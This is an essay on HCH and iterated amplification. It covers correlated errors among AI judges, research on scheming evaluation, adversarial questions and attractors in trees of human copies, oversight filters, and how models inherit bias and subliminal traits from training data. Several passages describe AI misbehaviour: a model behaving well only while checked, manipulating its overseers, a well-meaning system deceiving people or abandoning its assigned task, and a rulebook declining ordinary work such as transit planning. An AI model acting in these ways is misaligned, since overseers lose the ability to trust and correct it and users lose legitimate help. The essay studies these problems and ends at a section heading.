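On the main set of questions φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and a panel of any size with the same φ would be equivalent to at most 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel got 72.0 per cent of the answers right and the best single model got 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. When they disagreed, the majority was wrong 37 per cent of the time, so unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones in these data, unlike in Hugh's example.

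Telling the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. The three most similar pairs came from different developers. By the same measure, groups of ten human answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. Kohli estimated this range by sampling from the pooled answers, so it is rough. It suggests that developers who want a second opinion would do better to hire different people than to add different models. It also suggests that the invented Hugh is a generous case. His copies' errors have a correlation of about 0.19, so an unlimited number of copies would be worth about 5.3 independent votes.

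In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, the overseer consults copies of one model, and there is no reason to think the copies' mistakes would be more independent than those of models from rival companies.

### Experts and the two boxes

In the cases so far, somebody outside the tree knew the right answer and could in principle find Hugh's blind spots by testing him. Wei Dai raised a harder case in 2023, in a discussion of OpenAI's alignment plans. He asked how people think about the general unreliability of human reasoning in relation to HCH. His examples of that unreliability were people's overconfidence on nearly every topic, including ethics, and the fact that most professional decision theorists apparently favour taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem. He invited Christiano to imagine how future historians would finish a sentence in which they concede that human reasoning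 is very unreliable and then write "HCH was a good approximation target for AI because".

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in the 1960s. In *Causal vs. evidential decision theory* (Donovan, 2016), a being who can predict people's choices with 99 per cent accuracy offers you two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000, and the other is closed. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. The being has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that you would take both.

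People who take one box point out that they can expect about 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while people who take both can expect about $11,000. People who take both reply that the being has already filled the closed box or left it empty, so nothing you do now can change that, and taking both gives you $1,000 more either way.

In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers, 39 per cent of 1,071 respondents accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem and 31 per cent towards taking one, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an online commentary on the survey, gives figures of 73 and 21 per cent for the 48 decision theorists. The commentator thinks the decision theorists are "astonishingly wrong" and believes the general public takes one box more often than two.

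Wei Dai's example is evidence of unreliability only if taking two boxes is a mistake, which is disputed. The experts know the argument about expected winnings and reject it. Philosophers also disagree about how to settle the question. *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of an essay collection published in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes a test used by Greene, a contributor to the book, which judges decision theories by how well they bring about what is valuable. When applied to people's dispositions to choose, this test favours taking one box even when you can see what is in both. Someone who takes two boxes could see that as a reason to reject the test.

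Developers can test a candidate's arithmetic because they have an answer key. To screen for a blind spot about Newcomb's problem, they would first have to decide who is right, and if they consulted specialists they would probably end up with a Hugh who takes both boxes. Hiring a team wouldn't help much, because a vote makes the majority view among experts more likely to win whether or not it is correct. If each of nine decision theorists had a 73 per cent chance of favouring two boxes, a majority of the team would favour it about 93 per cent of the time.

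Experts in other fields have shared mistakes for long periods. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give up the idea. Any number of copies of a physicist from 1880 would have agreed about the aether, and physicists needed outside evidence to correct the mistake. No such experiment is available for Newcomb's problem or for most of ethics.

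Christiano's 2021 point that most of H's errors don't add up to purposeful behaviour by the tree also applies here. He allowed that contractors' systematic errors could easily be worse than random, but thought they would have to be much worse than that before the system stopped being benign. By this standard, a tree of Hughs who all take two boxes is safe enough, because it may give bad advice to people who meet Newcomb's predictor but has no plan to harm them.

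But if the developers ask the tree whether a new AI system is safe to release, an honest mistake could do as much damage as a dishonest one. Wei Dai also complained that, in practice, sceptics need convincing objections to stop an AI company, when the company ought to have strong theoretical grounds before it goes ahead.

### Ten reports, one assumption

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, consider a plan for deciding whether a new AI is safe to release. Under this plan, AI agents do the research that shows whether the next, more capable AI is secretly pursuing goals of its own. The researchers argue that the overall conclusion can be badly overconfident even if the agents are honest and each piece of research is sound.

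In their example, an AI produces ten papers, each giving some evidence that its successor isn't scheming. Together the papers look very reassuring, but they may all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave. If that theory is false, all ten fail at once.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50 per cent before anyone reads the papers, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the AI is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that, after reading them all, there is still a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers are worthless and the chance of scheming is still 50 per cent. The probability is then

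0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.051

or about 5 per cent, roughly fifty times higher. More papers based on the same theory would never bring it below 5 per cent.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a milder form of this overconfidence in panels of AI judges. Ten judges provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Counting every vote as independent produced a statistically significant result in 79 per cent of the test panels, compared with 52 per cent when each judged item counted only once.

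Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlation to three sources, which are the AI agents' shared training, the human reviewers' shared biases, and the research's shared methods and assumptions. They are writing about research done by AI agents, but a tree of Hughs has all three in a stronger form, since the same person chose the methods, does the research and reviews it. The branches work separately, but the top Hugh has to combine ten estimates that may all rest on one of his own beliefs. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight methods, including iterated amplification, assume a single person can judge each subtask correctly. They also say these methods have no good way to recombine subtasks whose uncertainties are correlated.

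The top Hugh knows that his helpers are copies of him, so he needn't treat ten agreeing reports as ten independent pieces of evidence. But how far he should discount them depends on how likely their shared assumptions are to be false, which is hard for him to judge. He could ask a copy to list all the assumptions behind the reports, but the copy would probably list only those Hugh recognises as assumptions and leave out the ones he thinks are plain facts.

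Safety engineers draw diagrams of which pieces of evidence depend on which others, and Bowkis and colleagues think such methods may help. Relying on fewer pieces of evidence also makes the dependencies easier to follow, but in the tree Hugh then has to choose which pieces matter most.

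## Can a careful, well-meaning person behave badly inside HCH?

Suppose the developers find a Hugh who is kind and careful, has few blind spots, and has never deceived anyone. The philosophy student who imagined HCH as a sealed research wing thought that choosing such a Hugh gives the developers most of what they need. The student reasoned that if Hugh wouldn't deliberately mislead the people who rely on him, HCH won't either, because it is made of copies of him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who otherwise criticizes Christiano's scheme, accepts part of this. He says an exact imitation of a person is exactly as aligned as that person, and he was willing to call Christiano himself reasonably aligned.

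The student went on to look for exceptions, and the people who commented on the paper found more.

### The building that copies a researcher

In the student's building, the researcher takes a question from the lobby into a research wing, and the door locks behind him for several hours. Inside he has a library, a computer without internet access, a pantry and a mailroom with a pneumatic tube. Whenever he sends a question down the tube, the building makes a copy of him in a copy of the wing, where time runs so fast that the reply seems to come straight back. The copy has a mailroom too, so he can send questions the same way. To the people in the lobby, the researcher seems to come out with his answer at once.

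The student describes this answer as the one the researcher would have reached given time to follow up every relevant line of thought. The answer should serve the goals of whoever chose the researcher, provided he shares them. He also does a day's work in good faith and then stops, unlike a program that maximises some score regardless of the consequences.

### Questions that change a person's goals

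People have considered only a tiny share of the questions somebody could ask them. A large HCH would consider far more, and the student worried that one of these might lead a copy to change his goals so much that he stopped answering in good faith. The copies above him would still have every reason to trust his messages, even though he was now trying to steer them.

The student calls these "adversarial questions", by analogy with the inputs that make a trained model fail. A model that learns to spot bone tumours from one hospital's X-rays may come to rely on the tint that the hospital's machine gives its images. At a hospital whose images have a different tint, it may report a tumour in every image, or in none. Hugh's good conduct might similarly depend on some feature of the questions he has met so far.

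Ideologies have persuaded many people to abandon their earlier goals, so text can clearly have this effect on some readers. The student thinks careful selection removes most of this risk, because a sober, wary researcher is hard to convert. A believable threat to Hugh or to people he cares about is more worrying, since a level head doesn't help much if the threat is real. Hugh may also be vulnerable to texts that nobody has ever thought of. There are 27²⁸⁰, or about 10⁴⁰⁰, possible 280-character questions using only 26 letters and a space. Nearly all are gibberish, but it would be surprising if people had already found the ones with the strongest effects.

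Hugh is unlikely to come across such a text by chance. The student compares this with picking library books at random, which is much less likely to convert you than reading books recommended by someone who wants to convert you. The greater danger is that a copy of Hugh runs a powerful search program that finds something that persuades him.

The student proposes several changes to the scheme. Hugh gets a rulebook that forbids open-ended searches and requires him to decline certain subjects. Copies send each other only short messages, which leaves less room for a harmful argument to spread, as in low-bandwidth oversight. Other copies review each copy's work and cut off any branch that seems to be acting against the rest, which roughly doubles the amount of work. If a question is out of bounds, the tree returns a message that it can't safely answer. The student thinks the problem can be solved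 this way, but expects the result to be slower and less capable than rival systems.

Wei Dai thought the student was overselling these remedies. The rulebook stops Hugh from running dangerous searches, but a rival's AI could run one outside the tree and send in a harmless-looking message that led a copy of Hugh to write the harmful question himself. Dai also asked what people would lose if HCH declined questions about politics and decision theory, the study of rational choice, which includes Newcomb's problem. They might have to give up on its help with moral and social progress, and if competitors confronted them with a decision-theoretic problem, they might have to solve it without HCH.

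The student accepted much of this. The paper had assumed that no adversary with AI tools could reach the tree. The student thought politics could wait for a later, better AI, because people reason so badly about it. Decision theory worried the student more, because researchers would probably need some of it to finish the alignment work they wanted HCH for. The student hoped the copies could avoid its most dangerous parts, but admitted that this answer was inadequate.

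A strict rulebook would also rule out a lot of ordinary work. For example, choosing a city's transit system is a political question, so the tree of Hughs might have to decline it.

### A good person with a trillion dollars

The commenter who suggested reading H as "human process" thought that Hugh could behave unexpectedly without any change in his values. The commenter pointed out that if a person wouldn't do something, it doesn't follow that the same person with a trillion dollars wouldn't do it. Hugh at the top of the tree has a billion assistants. At best the tree shares his values, but his plans also depend on what he can do. He might never mislead a city council in ordinary life, yet do it if he had worked out that the council was about to do something monstrous and there was no time to persuade it otherwise.

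In the commenter's deliberately contrived example, H knows that writing "42" will save the world and that writing anything else will doom it. When somebody asks, "What is the capital of France?", any decent H writes "42", and so does HCH if it works as intended. H fails to answer the question because H is good, and most people wouldn't want a base human who wrote "Paris" instead.

The commenter uses "task-alignment" to mean carrying out the assigned task as well and as decently as possible, and "alignment" to mean doing what a person would want. The two conflict whenever the person would rather you didn't do the task. So HCH is better described as taking in text and returning whatever text Hugh thinks best, and it is misleading to think of it as a tool that answers questions.

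In practice, the problem is more likely to be that people ask the wrong question. Suppose the council asks about transit, and the top Hugh concludes that accurately answering another question, perhaps about the water supply, would do a thousand times as much good. An aligned system would answer that other question. It could try to answer both, but there may be 100,000 questions more important than transit. The council could instead ask the tree what to ask, but then the tree would supply both the questions and the answers, and the commenter said that the people would be the tool, if anything was.

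They would also lose a useful warning sign. If a good HCH sometimes manipulates people for their own benefit, catching it manipulating someone doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong.

The student replied that a meek system would be enough, one that works on whatever people ask, however poor the question. People could use it as a research assistant to design something better. The commenter agreed that a meek assistant would be fine, but had seen no argument that iterated amplification would produce one. The case for trusting the scheme is that it imitates a human. A meek system would sometimes have to act differently from that human, and anyone who wants one needs a separate reason to trust it in those cases.

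Developers could reject any answer that strays from the task. But if H knew that only "42" would save the world and he wasn't allowed to write it, he would look for a way to convey it within the rules. The check makes it harder for him to depart from the task but doesn't reduce his desire to do so.

The example depends on H knowing something that real copies would hardly ever know. A Hugh who is estimating the cost of track maintenance can't save the world by writing something else, so the estimate is the most useful thing he can write. The commenter worried that this could change suddenly. If the developers ask the tree for information that would let them complete a much more powerful AI, the answer will have enormous consequences, and a thoughtful Hugh will know it. The developers may have built the tree to answer such questions, and we can't infer much about how he would handle them from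 how he handles ordinary ones.

Hugh could also mistakenly decide that something matters more than his task. If one copy in a million does this in a ten-level tree of 1.11 billion copies, about 1,100 will abandon their tasks. Nearly all of them will be at or near the bottom, where each can directly mislead only the copy who asked him. The damage then depends on whether that copy passes on what he said.

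### Ideas that travel up the tree

Another writer on HCH described such messages as attractors, a term from the mathematics of systems that change over time. An attractor here is a fairly small set of messages such that someone who receives one tends to send another from the set. If people who read very sad text usually write something very sad in reply, then very sad text is an attractor. Careful reasoning might be one too, if well-thought-out answers encourage more of the same.

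An attractor has to recover from copying errors. A pattern of flashing lights that compelled each viewer to pass it on would be a terrible attractor, because one small error could break it. But if somebody passes on a slightly distorted mood or way of looking at a problem, the next person's habits tend to restore the original. So the writer expected the most powerful attractors to look like ordinary human nature, "just turned up to 11".

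The writer's guesses included a framing of the problem that everyone who hears it adopts, and a convincing argument that the tree should be doing something else. The writer also suggested an emotional tone, a joke too funny not to share, and a seductive conspiracy theory. Most of these aren't bad in themselves, but they would last because of people's psychological weaknesses rather than because they were true, so the writer expected them to make the tree's answers worse. The student had been imagining something closer to the flashing lights and changed their mind significantly. On this view, well-meaning copies can behave badly without any adversary or dangerous search.

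A small calculation shows when an idea would spread. Suppose each copy above the bottom level reads ten answers, and each answer containing the idea has a probability p of making him include it in his own. If xₖ is the share of copies at level k, counting from the bottom, whose answers contain the idea, then

xₖ₊₁ = 1 − (1 − p·xₖ)¹⁰

While the share is small, it is multiplied by about 10p at every level. If one reader in twenty passes an idea on, its share halves at each level until it dies out, but if half its readers pass it on, its share at first grows fivefold per level. The results below are for a ten-level tree in which one bottom copy in a million starts the idea.

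| Chance that a reader passes it on | Chance that the top copy's answer contains it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2 in a billion |
| 10% | 1 in a million |
| 20% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 82% |

The calculation treats each copy's reaction as independent. But identical Hughs would react to the same words in much the same way, so p is better understood as the share of working situations in which Hugh would pass the idea on.

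Developers could lower p by telling Hugh to ignore anything unrelated to his question. But if the copy estimating a tunnel's cost discovers that the ground above it is about to collapse, his warning has to travel up the same path, and the rule would stop it too. To let the warning through and stop the conspiracy theory, Hugh has to tell them apart. Another commenter pointed out that in a very large tree, copies at each level would have to choose among many urgent messages. The messages that reached the top would be the ones copies were most inclined to pass on, whether or not they were correct.

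One defender of HCH thought there was a strong case that it is aligned because it is just a group of humans, as long as the developers tell them not to run arbitrary programs. Someone replied that society is also a group of humans and often does things that no single intelligent person would decide to do.

Another defence was that if a faithful imitation of the researchers ends up in a strange attractor when it works on alignment, their own research would presumably have ended up there too. The writer agreed that ordinary thinking has attractors, but noted that HCH consists of a single psychology and that a message between copies carries much less than a person remembers from one day to the next. The defender answered that the tree could contain several people, perhaps a whole research community writing on a forum. This would help more against an idea that only Hugh finds irresistible than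 against one that appeals to nearly everybody.

The writer was most pessimistic about philosophy. If Hugh suspects he is stuck in an unproductive way of thinking and asks his copies for arguments that could change his outlook, he will mostly receive arguments that spread easily. The writer concluded that HCH is "highly subject to philosophical luck", because the result depends so much on Hugh's initial frame of mind.

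### More than one stable answer

Amplification leaves HCH unchanged, but it may leave other sets of answers unchanged too. In the comments under Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH*, the user cousin_it suggested there are probably many of these fixed points, some of them weird. One might be a "universal answer" that brainwashes Hugh into giving the same answer. In another, the tree might be irrationally convinced that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof.

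Something similar can happen without any brainwashing. Suppose someone asks Hugh whether the tree is trustworthy, and he puts the same question to the machine and repeats its reply. Either "yes" or "no" would then be consistent at every level, so Hugh's character doesn't determine which answer he gets.

Christiano said that if loops like this allow a bad solution, developers need to work to rule it out, and that he wouldn't count on a method "magically finding the answer".

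The writer on attractors illustrated the danger with a scene from a Harry Potter fan novel. Harry can send a note back in time and wants to use it to find the two prime factors of 181,429, which are 397 and 457. He decides that if the note he receives contains two numbers with that product, he will copy them and send them back. If it contains any other pair, he will write down the next pair to try. He thinks the only note he could copy unchanged is one with the right numbers. But the note says "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME" in shaky handwriting, and Harry is so frightened that he copies it and sends it back, so this note is consistent too. His rules covered only blank paper and pairs of numbers, but the result depended on how he would react to any possible note, and Hugh's rulebook has the same limitation.

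A finite tree mostly avoids having several solutions, because the copies at the bottom have nobody to consult and their answers determine the ones above. Training that builds the tree up one level at a time also has a definite starting point, although it may never converge. One commenter pointed out that if messages have a maximum length, only finitely many tables of answers are possible, so endless rounds of amplification must eventually repeat an earlier table and could cycle instead of settling on one. For example, a Hugh who always contradicts the machine would answer "yes" in one round and "no" in the next.

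### Human safety problems

Wei Dai sees these failures as part of a more general problem. He argues that designers shouldn't start by assuming that humans are safe and then try to prove that larger systems built from them are too. Trained models often fail when conditions differ from their training, and in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* he sees no reason why human values should be different. He warns that even an aligned AI could give people great power, or put them in entirely new circumstances, too quickly for their moral development to keep up.

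The comparison made him more pessimistic about people. He had thought they had something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases. He came to think that they probably behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, and badly in many of the situations around it.

He gave the example of playing a computer game and discovering that it has evolved creatures that seem sentient. It is hard to say whether you may switch the game off if you save it first, whether it matters that you never plan to resume it, or whether switching it off would be fine if another computer were running identical creatures. Nobody's instincts developed in response to such cases. Leaving the game running isn't a safe default either, because it might waste resources that could have done more good elsewhere.

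Hugh's copies are in an unfamiliar situation too. Dai has suggested making simulated people safer than people in the real world by putting them in a familiar, supportive virtual environment. The student's research wing, with its library and pantry, is a modest version of this. But Vladimir Slepnev pointed out that a person in such an environment might conclude that they are probably simulated and behave differently. Dai added that a selfish person might look after the simulated self instead of the real one. Even if Hugh has always been generous with his time, a copy of him may feel differently when he learns that he exists only for one day and one question.

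A safe environment can also leave people ignorant. The writer Christopher Hitchens thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate people, but he quickly changed his mind when he underwent it. A participant in one discussion used this case to argue for trusting people who are in a situation over people who judge it from a distance. Christiano replied that idealised people could choose to have whatever experiences they thought would improve their views. The participant accepted this once it was clear that these people could wait until they were ready. A copy who works for a day on a narrow question can't seek out such experiences or wait until it is ready for them.

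A researcher who had also thought about how people's values fail in unfamiliar conditions found Dai's analogy weaker than it looks. People can often tell when a case is strange and reason about it explicitly, and explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved. Image classifiers, by contrast, can fail on pictures barely different from their training images. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other but noted that both can be wrong in the same direction. He mentioned Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories as possible cases where other people had got past both checks, and he expected the checks to work less well against a more powerful optimiser.

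Christiano accepted that people behave badly on some inputs. He doubted that the analogy was very informative about solutions, because the options for improving people are so different from those for improving models. He and Dai also disagreed mildly about how urgent the problem is.

Some of those involved hoped to solve this by training the overseers. Dai asked how training could prepare people to control what AI systems do without being corrupted by that power. The reply was that this might be a problem but wasn't clearly a deal-breaker. Christiano again proposes using H in a way that allows for the weaknesses training can't remove, so developers would consider what situations they put H in as well as whether H is a good person.

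### Purposes that nobody in the tree chose

In January 2019 Christiano considered whether a large HCH might begin to pursue goals of its own. Evolution has no goals, but it produced creatures that do. Summarizing Christiano's argument, Rohin Shah says that selection among ideas in a tree of 10¹⁰⁰ humans should be much stronger than the selection that produced humans. So a huge tree might contain patterns of messages that act to preserve and spread themselves, even if every copy of the human is only trying to help.

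Purposeful behaviour could also start with one careful Hugh. Stuart Armstrong imagined being the H in an early round of training, satisfied with his own judgment but worried about how a later H would use much more powerful assistants. He might ask his assistants to find wording that would push later versions of H in the right direction, and test it on himself first. Armstrong stressed that he wouldn't have to be evil or selfish to do this, and that it might even be the moral choice. The next model would then learn to manipulate H by learning to reproduce his work.

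Wei Dai replied that Armstrong had left out corrigibility, which depends on H trying to keep the user in control. Armstrong's early H does not try to do this, although he is conscientious by ordinary standards.

Christiano proposed having the tree filter its own answers. Before a copy returns an answer, other copies with their own trees of helpers examine the complete record of how that copy reached it. They look for the strongest argument that something in the record is dangerous, then decide whether that argument justifies rejecting the answer. The check runs three times and the majority decides. If the answer fails, the tree returns a special symbol instead. The copies who did the work trusted their helpers' messages, but the checkers treat every message in the record as possibly hostile.

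Having other copies check a copy's work avoids one difficulty with reliability amplification, in which three copies vote on proposals. Sensible copies may fail to agree on one of 99 good answers, but checkers only have to answer yes or no. Checkers need more labour than the copy they check, though, which gives them more chances to go wrong. Three checks therefore help only if each copy is already quite reliable.

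The hoped-for defence against purposeful behaviour is universality, the supposed ability of a large enough tree to know whatever any smaller computation knows. If a pattern of messages is aimed at manipulating the top Hugh, it contains whatever makes the manipulation likely to work. A universal checker would know that too, and could reject the answer. Nobody has shown that a real tree would have this ability. Shah said he didn't understand Christiano's argument for the harder case, in which particular inputs nearly always cause a failure. He also wanted a concrete example of how purposeful behaviour could arise if each copy saw only a small set of inputs that were safe for him.

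A later writer tried to explain the filter with a parable about a social welfare team built on HCH. The team has ten years of successes and sincerely wants to improve people's lives. It then proposes to turn everybody's skin blue, because this scores better than any earlier proposal on the measures it has developed. A council of humans finds the idea strange but approves it, partly because of the team's good reputation. By the time anyone stops the project, a third of the world's skin is blue. In the alternative ending, one part of the filter searches for evidence that the team's measures don't cover, such as health data and what people have written about their bodies. A second part flags this evidence as a serious problem, and the team stops after turning four people blue.

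A commenter asked how this was better than telling human overseers to be conservative about anything that might go wrong. The writer had already admitted that nobody had specified what the filter's two parts would do. Christiano's version is more specific, but it uses copies of Hugh as checkers. The copies have different instructions, and one told to make the strongest case against an idea may well notice what Hugh missed when he first liked it. But if the idea appeals to Hugh for reasons he can't see, it could pass all three checks.

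## What does a model trained on the person's answers inherit?

The tree of Hughs is an ideal. In practice, people would use a model trained on data, and that data is its only link to Hugh. In iterated amplification, most of the data comes from H′, the model that stands in for him, so the finished model is two steps removed from the person the developers chose. It loses some of Hugh's traits in the process and picks up others he never had.

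### Copying Hugh and pleasing Hugh

Developers can train a model to write what Hugh would write, as in HCHᴾ, or what he would rate most highly, as in max-HCHᴬ, and the model inherits different faults in each case.

Suppose Hugh forgets the cost of buying land in one out of ten railway estimates, and never notices when someone else forgets it. A model that imitates him will also leave it out about one time in ten. If the model is then trained on the scores Hugh gives its estimates, it will eventually leave the land out every time, because estimates without the land look cheaper and Hugh is slightly happier with a cheap railway. Imitation alone can't explain this, since Hugh remembers the land nine times out of ten.

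A model trained to imitate Hugh also picks up habits that have little to do with accuracy, such as his way of rounding figures or opening a report. A model trained on his approval picks these up only if he likes them in other people's work, and it can learn to do things that he admires but can't do himself.

Some evidence on imitation comes from models fine-tuned on books. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) found the largest biases in the categories of sexual orientation and gender, and very little variation for race. The pattern was similar across models, and the paper takes this as a sign that the biases come mainly from the books and not from the design of the model. But after training, Llama 3 70B mentioned Christianity and Islam much less often than before, while Gemini mentioned both more often, so the starting model has some influence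 on what it learns from a text.

Developers who train a model on people's approval can't ask a person to score millions of answers, so they usually train a reward model to predict how highly people would rate an answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and similar AI judges preferred structured answers 89.5 per cent of the time and wordy ones 60.1 per cent of the time. The paper looks for the cause in the training data, where earlier researchers had found that an answer's length correlates with its rating. If raters favour tidy answers because tidy answers are usually good, a reward model may learn to favour tidiness itself.

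Some of a reward model's preferences don't come from its raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes reward models that were trained on identical data with identical settings but kept different value biases from their base models, such as Llama and Gemma. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models can also be sensitive to the writing style of particular model families, so a system may get inflated scores just for familiar phrasing. If developers build H′ from an existing language model, it could likewise have preferences that Hugh has never had.

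Tracing a quirk back to particular people is hard. According to *Rejected Dialects* (2025), outsiders know little about who rated most of the datasets used to train reward models.

### What a thousand raters left behind

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) knew who their raters were. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers that a chatbot without safety filtering gave to prompts about gender. They scored each answer on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

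People who rated the same answer disagreed about 85 per cent of the time, and some of the disagreement correlated with gender, politics and race. Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did.

Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on each group's ratings, using the same number of ratings from each, and repeated this with seven models of between 1 and 14 billion parameters. The results differed by a few percentage points:

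| Raters compared | Quality measured | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative | Emotional awareness | 5.0 points in favour of the liberals' model |
| White and Black | Emotional awareness | 4.7 points in favour of the White raters' model |
| Female and male | Toxicity | 3.4 points in favour of the women's model |

In all three comparisons, the group that was harder to please on a quality produced the model that did better on it. We would expect this if approval passes on whatever the raters don't object to. The result doesn't show that the stricter group was right, since any measure of emotional awareness reflects someone's standards.

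How the ratings were handled mattered more than which group gave them. Keeping every conflicting rating in the training data cut toxicity by about 53 per cent more than training on the majority's view did. A five-point scale cut it by 22 per cent more than a two-option scale. So developers who use a team as their base human might lose something by making the team agree on one answer before training the model on it.

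The experiment is very different from iterated amplification. The raters judged short, finished answers, nobody split up a question, and there was only one round of training. It also compared groups, not individuals, and agreement within the groups was low, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. One careful H who rates consistently might have a clearer effect on a model than any of these groups did.

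### What else the data gives away

The questioner who worried in 2021 about H's motives was also concerned that a model might learn why the data looks the way it does, in addition to learning to do what people did or what they liked. Developers who want to convey some lesson X actually give the model the output of people trying to convey X. The questioner was less worried about bias in those people's answers than about what a model could infer from the pattern of the bias.

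Suppose the contractors who make up H estimate costs well, except that they estimate too low for any project the mayor likes, because the mayor's office pays for their work. A model trained on thousands of their estimates could memorise each low estimate separately. But a single fact, that these contractors are afraid to offend whoever pays them, predicts all the low estimates, and a good learner tends to pick up facts like that. When asked about a different project with another powerful backer, the model may then estimate too low again, even though none of the contractors taught it to.

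The questioner's own case is worse. There, H would like to use the tree's resources for something more beneficial and answers directly only to stay on the project. A model trained on this H's answers could learn to give the expected answer while someone is checking.

Christiano mostly didn't think this was a major issue. He relied on the developers to collect data on the questions that matter and to keep monitoring the model. In the bad case he pictured, the model's outputs would offer H's contractors bribes or threaten them, which he said would make the job stressful. The developers would flag a model that kept producing such outputs, and if all went well, training wouldn't reinforce the behavior. The questioner answered that persuasion was a more likely form of pressure than extortion, but admitted being too confused to offer much more than a vague argument.

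Christiano's replies work well when somebody can see the model behaving badly, but less well in the case of the frightened contractors. Collecting more data on the questions that matter gives the model more soft estimates to learn from and makes the contractors' fear easier to infer. To correct this, the developers would need to notice the pattern or get some of their data from people the mayor doesn't pay.

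*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, a research proposal that came out of work with Christiano at OpenAI, tries to leave the model less room to draw its own conclusions. It uses machine learning only for questions from the same distribution as the training questions. For other questions, people supervise how the system generalises, aiming for an answer like the one a human would give after learning from all the data the model has seen. The proposal still has serious open questions. If it worked, the model would inherit H's way of generalising instead of its own, so the choice of H would matter somewhat more.

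### Owls in lists of numbers

A reader could see the contractors' soft estimates in the data, but experiments since 2025 show that a model can also pick up traits that no reader could find in its training data. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the subliminal learning procedure that Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. The experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. Then they train a "student" model on the remaining replies, without showing it the instruction about cats, and ask for its favourite animal. The student often says it is the cat.

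A possible explanation is that concepts and numbers become linked inside a model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a case in which anything that made a model more likely to write "owl" also made it more likely to write "087", and showing it "087" could make it favour owls. On this view, a teacher that favours owls writes slightly unusual numbers, and a student that learns to write the same numbers starts to favour owls too.

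Several things weaken or remove the effect:

- **A change of prompt.** Nief and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves. Under the standard opening instructions that the students had seen in training, one student named wolves 50.4 per cent of the time, up from 8.9 per cent before training. Without those instructions the figure fell to 12.9 per cent.
- **A different way of training.** The students learned through LoRA, a cheap method that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small add-on. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest for add-ons of middling size and disappeared when they trained all the weights.
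- **Hiding a few positions.** Most of the effect depends on rare points in the lists where teachers with different favourite animals would write different digits. When the training skips those points, the trait mostly fails to pass.
- **Scrambling the data.** *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. It also argues that teacher and student must start from the same initial weights.

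The newest results conflict with part of this list. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) worked with small models whose history they knew exactly. A trait passed from teacher to student when they trained all of the student's weights. They also replaced a teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random in the same proportions, which removes any order. This kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in their smallest models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in larger ones. The models in the two sets of experiments differ greatly in size, which may explain some of the conflict.

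Their main result concerns teachers and students that are different models. They counted the students that were more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal than every student in a comparison group whose teacher had no favourite. They then measured the gain among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat the whole comparison group | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
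| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

So traits can cross between unrelated models, but the effect is usually tiny.

These experiments are fairly reassuring about using Hugh as the base human, but less so about using H′. Hugh shares no weights with any model, so the experiments give little reason to think that a model would pick up his private enthusiasms from his cost estimates. But developers would probably build H′ and the main model, X, from the same base model, because that is cheaper, and X then learns from a very large number of answers that H′ wrote. H′ and X would be as similar as the teacher and student in the first row of the table. X could therefore pick up a trait that H′ has and Hugh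 lacks, even if the trait doesn't show up in any answer that a person reads.

Building H′ and X from different base models would be an obvious but incomplete precaution. Tang and colleagues mention two other experiments in which preferences passed between different model families through ordinary text, which can carry a trait in more ways than numbers can. Developers also cannot find out what H′ will pass on just by questioning it. When Tang and colleagues rewrote a teacher's training documents in the first person, the teacher's preference grew stronger but its students picked up less of it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often become more likely to give answers related to the teacher's trait, so a test for one favourite colour could miss a changed preference for other colours.

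### Ten generations

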